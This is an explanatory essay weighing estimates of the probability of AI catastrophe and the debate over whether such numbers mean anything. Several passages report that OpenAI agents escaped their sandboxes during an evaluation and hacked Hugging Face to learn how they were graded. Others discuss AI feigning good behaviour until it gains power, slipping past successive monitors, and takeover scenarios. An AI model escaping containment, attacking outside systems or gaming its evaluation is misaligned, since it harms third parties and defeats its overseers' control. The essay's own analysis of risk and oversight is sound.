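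He is right that rejecting certainty does not justify an estimate as low as 25%. A reader could accept all the essay's arguments against inevitable power-seeking and still put the risk at 60%. The essay gives no number, so it gives no reason to prefer 25%. This omission also seems to have misled some of its critics. Shapira found it odd that Amodei was not "carving out a couple percent for doom", although four months earlier Amodei had publicly put the risk more than ten times as high.

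### Estimates short of certainty

Several researchers reject MIRI's near-certainty but give figures well above Amodei's. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. As chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization that studies how to align superintelligence, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years and wanted governments to slow its development. He thought agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is best known as the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over much of the work of AI research.

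Christiano's figures, from 2023, are the most detailed.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Condition or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 70% to 80% | AI destroys humanity or does it catastrophic harm | None |
| Irving (October 2026) | 50% | AI disaster | Someone creates superintelligence |
| Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within ten years of building powerful AI |
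| Christiano | 22% | AI takes over | None |
| Christiano | 20% | Most people die | Within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

Christiano defines powerful AI as AI that makes human labor obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks his totals into parts. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for AI that people build and 7% for still smarter AI that those systems build later. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from takeover and nine from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism during a period of rapid change. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, those nine points, and 15 points for futures that people ruin in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia.

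Christiano's 20% is slightly lower than Amodei's 25%, while his 46% is almost twice as high. The 46% is probably the better match for "really, really badly", since Amodei also fears permanent dictatorship. Even the 20% is not quite an estimate of extinction, because billions could survive if "most people" died.

Christiano expected a 15% chance that human-built AI would take over, but thought it would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. This supports Amodei's view that the risk is not fixed, although 15% is still a long way from "very small". Christiano also warned people not to read much into the exact numbers, saying that they had half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. So much of the gap between his 46% and Amodei's 25% could be noise.

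Irving's 50% assumes that someone creates superintelligence, which may never happen. Someone who agreed with him, but saw only a 50% chance of superintelligence and no risk without it, would have an overall estimate of 25%. Irving expected superintelligence within a few years, so his overall estimate is probably not far below 50%. Kokotajlo's figure has no such condition, so it is further from Amodei's than a comparison with Irving's 50% suggests.

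### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

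Coxon expected people to dismiss his post as marketing. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express the same fear in private. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote. By the next day, the post had more than 115 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI more capable than its overseers, said AI developers believe their technology could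 cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He said that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but was worried about future systems that could improve themselves beyond human control.

Many people saw his post as either a blunder or an attempt to make Anthropic's products sound powerful when the company was weeks away from a stock-market listing. Coxon had a good answer to the second charge, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That answer doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build would be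 a strange way to attract them.

When Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, he warned that if alignment methods are no more robust by the time someone builds superintelligence, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Axios reported that he also said most people could then die. In 2023 he had put the chance of AI takeover at only about 50%, even if nobody tried to prevent it. The new statement has a different condition, but "I expect" suggests a probability above 50%, so he may have become more pessimistic. A commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* thought he had softened his tone because he was now a director.

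Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at "more than 10%", and several reports printed his figure beside Amodei's 25%. Hubinger's number is lower, but it is a minimum and refers to a worse outcome. Amodei's estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which could still leave most people alive, and he set no time limit.

Christiano gave a 20% chance that most people die and a 46% chance of a ruined future of any kind, which allows a rough comparison between Hubinger and Amodei. If Hubinger's beliefs had the same proportions, a chance of mass death above 10% would imply a chance of ruin above 23%. That figure would be higher after allowing for extinction being worse than mass death. With the same proportions, Amodei's 25% would imply about an 11% chance that most people die. On these assumptions, Hubinger is at least about as worried as Amodei, and probably more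 so.

Hubinger may not share those proportions. If he thinks almost any AI disaster would kill everyone, his estimate of the total risk for the decade could be only slightly above 10%, and he would be less worried than Amodei overall. His remark about having no plan is harder to reconcile with Amodei's optimism about what the right choices could achieve, because Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Amodei's company, does not yet know what the right technical choices are for superintelligence.

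## The case that the risk is much lower

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's Nobel Prize equivalent, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he called Amodei "completely deluded" (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Rather than give a percentage, he has said that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. Someone who agreed with him and put the chance of a nuclear holocaust at 5% might put AI doom at 1%.

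The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the risk is low because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks too many separate things would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Intelligence and the urge to dominate

LeCun argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* describes a post he wrote as Meta's chief AI scientist. He wrote that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss, and that people climb hierarchies because they have an urge to, which is much stronger in some than in others. On this view, a machine could be extremely intelligent without any desire to dominate.

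In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he also expects future systems to pursue fixed objectives within built-in guardrails and so be safe by design. He compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. His confidence doesn't depend on AI staying weak, since he expects human-level AI within five to ten years, though probably not from today's language models.

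But MIRI's argument for power-seeking applies to any system that plans its way around obstacles, even one with no urge to dominate, and LeCun wants to build exactly that kind of system. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called for systems that can plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". Such a system's safety would depend on its guardrails. A rule like "Don't harm anyone" is easy to state, but somebody has to turn it into a test that a computer can apply to plans no human has thought of.

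LeCun argues that engineers will have time to get this right. He told an audience in Seoul in October that AI develops gradually, in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report on the talk by the Korean site iNews24, quotes him in its headline calling AI rule over humanity science fiction. If progress is gradual, developers can see guardrails fail in weak systems and fix them, so they are less likely to face MIRI's single critical attempt unprepared.

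The claim that progress will be gradual is the part of his case that events in 2026 have weakened most. Even LeCun, who said in Seoul that current AI merely reproduces what humans already know, now makes exceptions for mathematics and software development. These exceptions hurt the argument because AI research depends heavily on both fields, and original work in them feeds the recursive self-improvement that alarmed Amodei in September.

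In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini when asked about the attack. He said the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of agents took part in order to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

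LeCun is right that this motive has nothing to do with ruling the world. But the incident supports MIRI's argument at least as well, because agents with an ordinary task treated another company's security as an obstacle. Amodei's 25% is a guess about what will happen, and people may fail to prevent something "preventable", as OpenAI did when it didn't build better sandboxes before July.

### AI as a normal technology

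*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the most developed version of the low-risk view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can stay in control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

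Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to become power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Alignment researchers often assume that very capable AI will end up with great power, and try to make sure it uses that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from getting that power. They suggest audits, constant monitoring, automatic cutoffs, reversible actions, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. Narayanan was still making this case in October 2026, in an interview on The Ezra Klein Show titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

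They also expect AI to change society over decades. A new method has to become a product, and then people have to reorganize their work around it. After Edison opened his first central power station, it took nearly 40 years for electricity to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because learning by trial and error would have caused crashes.

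Slow adoption should also filter out dangerous systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. However, an AI could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. That is a fair point, but examining a model's internals can't yet rule out deception.

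Narayanan and Kapoor's essay challenges Amodei's number less than its reputation suggests. They say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities, partly because they object to using such numbers in policy. A median outcome without disaster is compatible with any risk of disaster below 50%, and Amodei also thinks things will most likely go well. The essay leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address the drone armies and AI-driven conquest that Amodei fears.

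Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research can help to find out. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid would either hit or miss, and further measurements could settle which. Their argument is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't help predict the result.

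### How the normal-technology view has fared

The economic evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that US growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Growth was faster later in 2026, but part of it came from companies spending heavily to build AI rather than from AI replacing workers. Amodei's forecast of mass white-collar job losses could still come true, but there is little sign of it so far.

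This evidence is much more relevant to jobs than to catastrophe because, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organization to adopt AI. Their optimism about attacks depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers. They argue that automated tools have been better than humans at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders benefited because they could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. But they don't expect an easy transition this time, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

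The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, when people put a system to use, and much less from development. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation. They got access by breaking in, not by being given important work after doing well at minor tasks, so slow adoption offers little protection against this kind of attack.

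Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is now in doubt because AI has improved so quickly that it competes with professional forecasters. It does not yet outperform them, but most of the gap the prediction relied on has closed.

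By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They had founded STABL, a research organization, with Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and much less on open-ended work. In their first tests, agents running on leading models wrote research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. That result can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models. AI can also speed up research a great deal without being able to write a good paper alone.

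None of this refutes their main thesis, which concerns what happens after a capability exists. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, many readers became more sympathetic to the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found this strange because their view didn't depend on models being weak. By the same reasoning, rapid progress in 2026 doesn't show that they were wrong.

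That defense probably has limits. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that AI won't be meaningfully smarter than people who are using AI. They admit that chess is an exception, since a player with a computer can hardly do better than make the computer's move, but they think few important tasks will be like chess. If running a company were like chess, a human supervisor would only slow things down, and companies would be tempted to do without one.

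### A chain of failures

Marcus (2026) wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in answer to Jacob Coxon's warning, two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Marcus argues that AI could exterminate humanity only if it were superintelligent and trying to take over, people failed to unplug it, and it had a way to kill everyone. He says he has never seen the people he calls doomers treat that last step with any sophistication, and he thinks they know very little about how wars work. He expects superintelligence eventually but not soon, and he sees no sign that machines want power now.

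Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to biological attacks. Even with AI's advice, an attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and hands-on skill. Governments can make each of these harder to get, for example by tracking dangerous materials and requiring the DNA screening that Amodei also wants.

The argument is appealing because probabilities shrink quickly when multiplied. Suppose a disaster happens only if four safeguards all fail: training the AI to behave well, containing it, noticing trouble and switching it off. If each has a 45% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.45⁴, or about 4%.

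But the failures may share a cause. A company in a close race has a reason to skimp on all four safeguards at once. Training takes time, containment slows researchers down, monitoring costs money, and switching off a leading model gives rivals an opening. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a reckless race, in which each safeguard fails 80% of the time, and that without such a race each fails only 10% of the time. Each safeguard still has a 45% chance of failing overall. Yet the chance that all four fail is now

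0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 20%.

That is five times the first answer, although no safeguard has become less reliable on average. One failure is evidence of a race, so it makes the next failure more likely. With these numbers, the chance that the second safeguard fails rises from 45% to 72% once the first has failed. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one takes the earlier failures into account, but people who assess the steps one at a time can easily forget this.

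dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, makes a version of this objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. The profit motive and the competition between the United States and China will push AI past the obstacles that are supposed to slow it down. A capable, deceptive AI could be a common cause as well, because the skill that gets it past one monitor might get it past the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the worry about races by arguing that self-driving car companies raced too, and the careful one did best. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that competition didn't reward caution in social media, because it was hard to trace harm to a particular product and regulators were slow. Unlike a car crash, a plague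 that someone designed with AI's help might be hard to trace to the company that made the AI, and taking away that company's license after a civilization-scale disaster would be too late to prevent it.

Their stronger answer is to put some safeguards outside the AI companies. A hospital that secures its computers, or a DNA company that screens its orders, isn't racing to build superintelligence. If two of the four safeguards are independent of the race, the risk is much lower.

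| How the four safeguards fail | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 4% |
| All more often during a race | 20% |
| Two more often during a race, two independently | 7% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much who runs the defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in these outside defenses, and they admit that the US government has a poor record of doing so. Their low-risk future therefore depends on people making good choices, much as Amodei's does.

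Some early steps toward catastrophe happened in 2026, when agents escaped containment and attacked outside systems, but the damage was limited and the later steps did not happen. Axios reported in September that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before doomsday was possible. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Marcus would expect this pattern, but so would someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in 2029, so it is little evidence for one view over the other.

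### Serious harm without extinction

Superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, have also given low probabilities of extinction from AI. But people who doubt that AI will kill everyone don't necessarily think it will go well, and several critics of the extinction warnings are very worried about other ways AI could go badly.

Marcus thinks talk of extinction has helped make AI companies richer and more powerful. He regards that concentration of power as highly dangerous in itself, and says that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove to be one of humanity's worst mistakes. The programmer Armin Ronacher does not expect extinction even if nobody slows down. In Ronacher (2026), *P(doom)*, he still shares many of Amodei's concerns, including networks of hijacked computers that nobody can get rid of, and worries most about what AI will do to people. Narayanan and Kapoor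 list mass surveillance, worsening inequality, democratic decline and support for authoritarian governments as harms that are unlikely to be existential "but still extremely serious".

Some of this could count as things going "really, really badly". Someone might see a 1% chance of extinction, a 7% chance of a lasting AI-backed dictatorship, and a 12% chance of a recoverable catastrophe that kills millions. If those outcomes don't overlap, the total is 20%, within Amodei's range. This person could agree with Marcus about extinction and still give Amodei's answer to the question he was asked in Washington.

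LeCun dismisses the risk of extinction and blames the agents' attacks on bad engineering. He also objects to warnings about job loss. Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, reported that objection in May, when Amodei was the best-known executive predicting job losses.

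## The case against giving any number

Some critics object to putting any number on AI doom, whether it is 1% or 90%. They say a figure like Amodei's doesn't specify what would happen or by when, and nobody has past cases or an accepted theory to calculate it from. They also say it presents a feeling as a measurement, and that people believe it mainly because of who said it. Amodei hates the term p(doom) and might agree with some of this.

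### Which disaster, by when, and on what condition

In Washington, Amodei gave no definite outcome, time limit or condition. To see how much that matters, suppose he had three dangers in mind and gave them these invented probabilities: 12% that people lose control of AI, 8% that someone uses it for a devastating attack, and 7% that a government uses it to build a dictatorship nobody can overthrow. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is

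1 − 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.93 ≈ 25%.

Adding the three probabilities would give 27%, but that counts some futures twice. If the dangers tended to occur together, the overall chance would be lower, possibly as low as 12%.

If a third of the loss-of-control cases killed everyone, and the other two dangers always left survivors, the chance of extinction would be only 4%. Someone with these beliefs could tell one interviewer 25% and another 4% without changing their mind.

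The time limit matters just as much. A total risk of 25% is about 2.8% a year over ten years, or about 1% a year over thirty. Anyone planning safety research would want to know which period applies, because an eight-year project would be nearly useless in the first case but might finish in time in the second. If the 25% assumes that powerful AI arrives, and the chance of that is 80%, the overall risk is 20%.

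These differences multiply. The table shows how the same invented beliefs answer five questions, taking 25% as the risk if powerful AI arrives.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI go very badly, if powerful AI arrives? | 25% |
| Will AI go very badly at all? | 20% |
| Will AI kill everyone, if powerful AI arrives? | 4% |
| Will AI kill everyone at all? | 3.2% |
| Will AI kill everyone in the next ten years, if the yearly risk stays the same for thirty? | About 1% |

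People do mix these questions up. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an article for the newsletter Not-Ship, Shendruk (2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then lists Amodei at 10% to 25%. With the numbers above, that would overstate his fear of extinction about sixfold. She also changes Evan Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Hubinger wrote in September 2026, so his decade ends in 2036. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance by then is about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

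Geoffrey Hinton's estimates are just as hard to pin down. In an interview reported by Fortune, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same range for the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%. AI could take over without killing everyone, and it could cause catastrophic harm without doing either, so a careful forecaster would probably give the three outcomes different numbers.

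A more precise question would fix the ambiguity in Amodei's 25%. Hubinger's figure is much clearer because it is for extinction within ten years. The ambiguity is therefore a fair complaint about Amodei's estimate but a poor argument against numbers in general.

### Nothing to count

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a skeptic that an estimate is right: count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a model they both trust, or appeal to the forecaster's own judgment. They think all three fail for extinction by AI.

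To estimate a probability by counting, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases. John Graunt, a London merchant, had a good one in 1662. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how he used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could redo his sums, and the next year's records would have exposed a bad mistake.

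People have tried to estimate the risk from AI using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few to establish a trend, and that they come from today's technology rather than the future systems people fear.

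A good model can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. In one of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes gives himself a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor give the real example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. AI depends on inventions and political decisions that follow no such pattern. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it must match the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control it.

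Using a model to estimate AI risk also involves awkward choices. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting essay contest, Bates calculated about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The essay mainly argues that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

Suppose disaster requires two steps, and a forecaster thinks the chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, independently of the other. In three of the four possible combinations, the risk of disaster is below 1%, and in the fourth it is about 66%. The average is about 17%. One person could truthfully report that the risk is probably below 1%, and another with identical beliefs could report 17%. The average is the better guide for someone deciding whether to take the risk, because it accounts for the one combination in which disaster is likely.

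Defenders of subjective probability reply that people put numbers on one-off events all the time. No company goes bankrupt often enough for anyone to calculate a frequency, yet investors guess at the chance and the share price reflects their guesses. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet gives this example in *how do we make uncertainty usable* and adds that even a common disease doesn't provide a clean frequency, because no patient is perfectly average. A reader objected that traders lose money when they guess badly, while AI researchers lose nothing by giving a bad p(doom). That is a good reason to trust a share price more than Amodei's 25%, but it doesn't show that a guess can't be a probability.

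The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that choosing a reference class is a problem for every interpretation of probability. Cosmos Institute's essay uses his argument against p(doom), on the grounds that the estimate depends on whether one thinks of AI extinction as a technology going wrong, the loss of a species, or the arrival of a new kind of intelligence. But an insurer faces the same choice when it decides whether to treat a customer as a typical 60-year-old or a typical owner of an old sports car. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference is one of degree, but they report that estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, while estimates of AI risk vary by a factor of 100 or more.

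That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which people normally check against a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record can reveal little about how well someone forecasts rare events. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1%, telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

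Errors are easier to detect in a figure as high as 25% than in a much smaller one. If a forecaster gave 25% to 40 events that each really had a 1% chance, they would expect about ten to happen. Probably none would, so the mistake would be obvious. Nobody can check Amodei's estimate this way, because nobody can find 40 events like the arrival of powerful AI.

### A hunch with a percent sign

Hinton regards his own estimate of 10% to 20% as a guess. Axios reported that he told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. He also called his figure "just gut" in an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, according to The Singju Post's transcript. When an earlier interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to *Geoffrey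 Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

But Hinton thinks some guesses are better than others. He told the BBC's Newsnight in September that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate and 1% would be silly, though he said in the same answer that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported on the interview.

Those remarks are probably compatible, though they sound contradictory. Even if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, he can rule out 1%, because a person can know too little to choose between 10% and 20% yet still see no grounds for being 99% sure of safety. Ignorance alone isn't enough to rule out 1%, since people are also ignorant about aliens, and hardly anyone gives a 10% chance that they will land this decade. For AI there is at least a positive reason for concern, because companies are trying to build systems smarter than people and don't yet know how to control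 them.

A single percentage doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for a Georgetown University research center, explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, which would make four in six, and Lohn calls this Plausibility. If you guess that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, the only one of the three numbers that Lohn calls probability.

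Lohn uses three numbers to describe an expert's position on catastrophe: the strength of the evidence for it (*C*), the strength of the evidence against it (*N*), and the expert's ignorance (*I*). They add up to one, and the probability is *C* divided by *C* + *N*. Two experts who both say 25% could therefore have very different levels of ignorance.

| | Evidence for (*C*) | Evidence against (*N*) | Ignorance (*I*) | Probability | Plausibility (*C* + *I*) |
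|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Almost wholly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

One expert might say 25% with nothing more to learn, while another might say 25% with almost no evidence, so that research could move the estimate a long way in either direction. A government might reasonably respond to the first estimate by deciding whether to accept the risk, and to the second by funding a lot of research before deciding anything. Amodei stresses how little researchers understand about their own models, so his estimate is probably closer to the second.

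Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, as Lohn admits, and the methods for combining experts' answers can give strange results. But they would at least keep listeners from mistaking a guess for a finding.

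The Cosmos Institute's essay argues that a p(doom) can't be wrong, because no outcome would contradict it. That is true of any single forecast between 0% and 100%, but weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts that people can check against what happened, and p(doom) has no such record.

The essay proposes that researchers instead test narrower claims, such as whether a particular kind of training makes a model deceptive. Researchers should run such tests, which are also the best evidence for revising a p(doom). But these tests won't show how governments or rival companies would respond to a deceptive model, so somebody still has to judge the overall risk.

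### Who is giving the number

Hubinger's post in September 2026 drew a different complaint from Shendruk, who calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that when a well-known expert gives one, the expert's reputation takes the place of the missing data. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, such as a scam in which criminals used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

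Jake Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, made the same complaint two days earlier. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) writes that most people without technical training, including journalists, take "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic for an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, while researchers who predict extinction by AI have nothing comparable. Gold also points out that Hubinger finished college in 2019, and that neither he nor Jacob Coxon has ten years of professional experience.

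Gold was partly responding to the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who had written on 13 September that it was irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Well before that, in the conference talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, Cantrill (2023) had challenged the idea that AI is bound to threaten humanity's existence.

The same month, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science". According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he added that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist said it. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI, so Huang has an interest in people not fearing it. But he is right that Hinton's Nobel Prize doesn't make his guess a scientific result.

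Gold's argument about age is the weakest part of the complaint. Hinton has worked on neural networks for about half a century and gives much the same figure as Hubinger. The range of knowledge needed for such an estimate matters more. Hubinger's work gives him unusually good evidence about whether companies can control advanced AI, but much less about whether losing control would kill everyone, which depends on biology, infrastructure, armies and governments. His statement that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which contained no number, was therefore more useful than his percentage.

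The same standard applies to people who give low numbers. If nobody is an expert on extinction by AI, nobody has the expertise to rule it out, and the investor Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0% has less support than Hinton's estimate. Huang told Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, but even if that were true, it wouldn't show that AI is safe.

Experts' numbers are also less independent than they look. In 2024, Hinton said his own impression was above 50%, but his view was 10% to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Someone who cites Hinton's range alongside those opinions is counting some of the same guesses twice.

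Axios explained that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears a safety alarm. Newport responded to Hubinger in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Insiders who give a percentage on television or social media can expect the public to misunderstand it in this way unless they explain where it came from.

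### Why give one anyway

Gold wants people to warn about AI without "making up numbers". Cosmos Institute's essay likewise points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability of the next one. They fund several approaches at once, prefer reversible steps, and set thresholds for doing more. This is sensible, but somebody still has to choose the budget and thresholds, and that choice depends on how likely they think a pandemic is.

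Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk of an AI disaster by a tenth, and a disaster would be 100 times as bad as losing a year of AI's benefits. The pause is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. A government that accepts those two assumptions and rejects the pause is acting as if the risk were below 10%, even if no official ever gives a figure. Hinton made the point more simply when he told the Guardian that you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He said he was not making a prediction, only trying to convey that the risk is serious.

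Numbers also expose disagreements that words can hide. Gold writes that "of course AI poses serious risks", and Hubinger would surely say so too. It became clear how far apart they were only when Hubinger said "more than 10%". Similarly, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% as techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as evidence that numbers communicate badly. But without her number, they might have thought she agreed with them. They say 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts their limit at about 0.015%.

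A stated number is also easier to challenge. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus. Hickman argues that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful even in policy, partly because they let people track who forecasts AI progress well.

They can also force a person to respond to events. Take someone who starts at 25% and thinks a serious AI escape this year has a 60% chance if AI is heading for disaster, but only a 20% chance if it isn't. If an escape happens, the estimate should rise to

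(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 50%.

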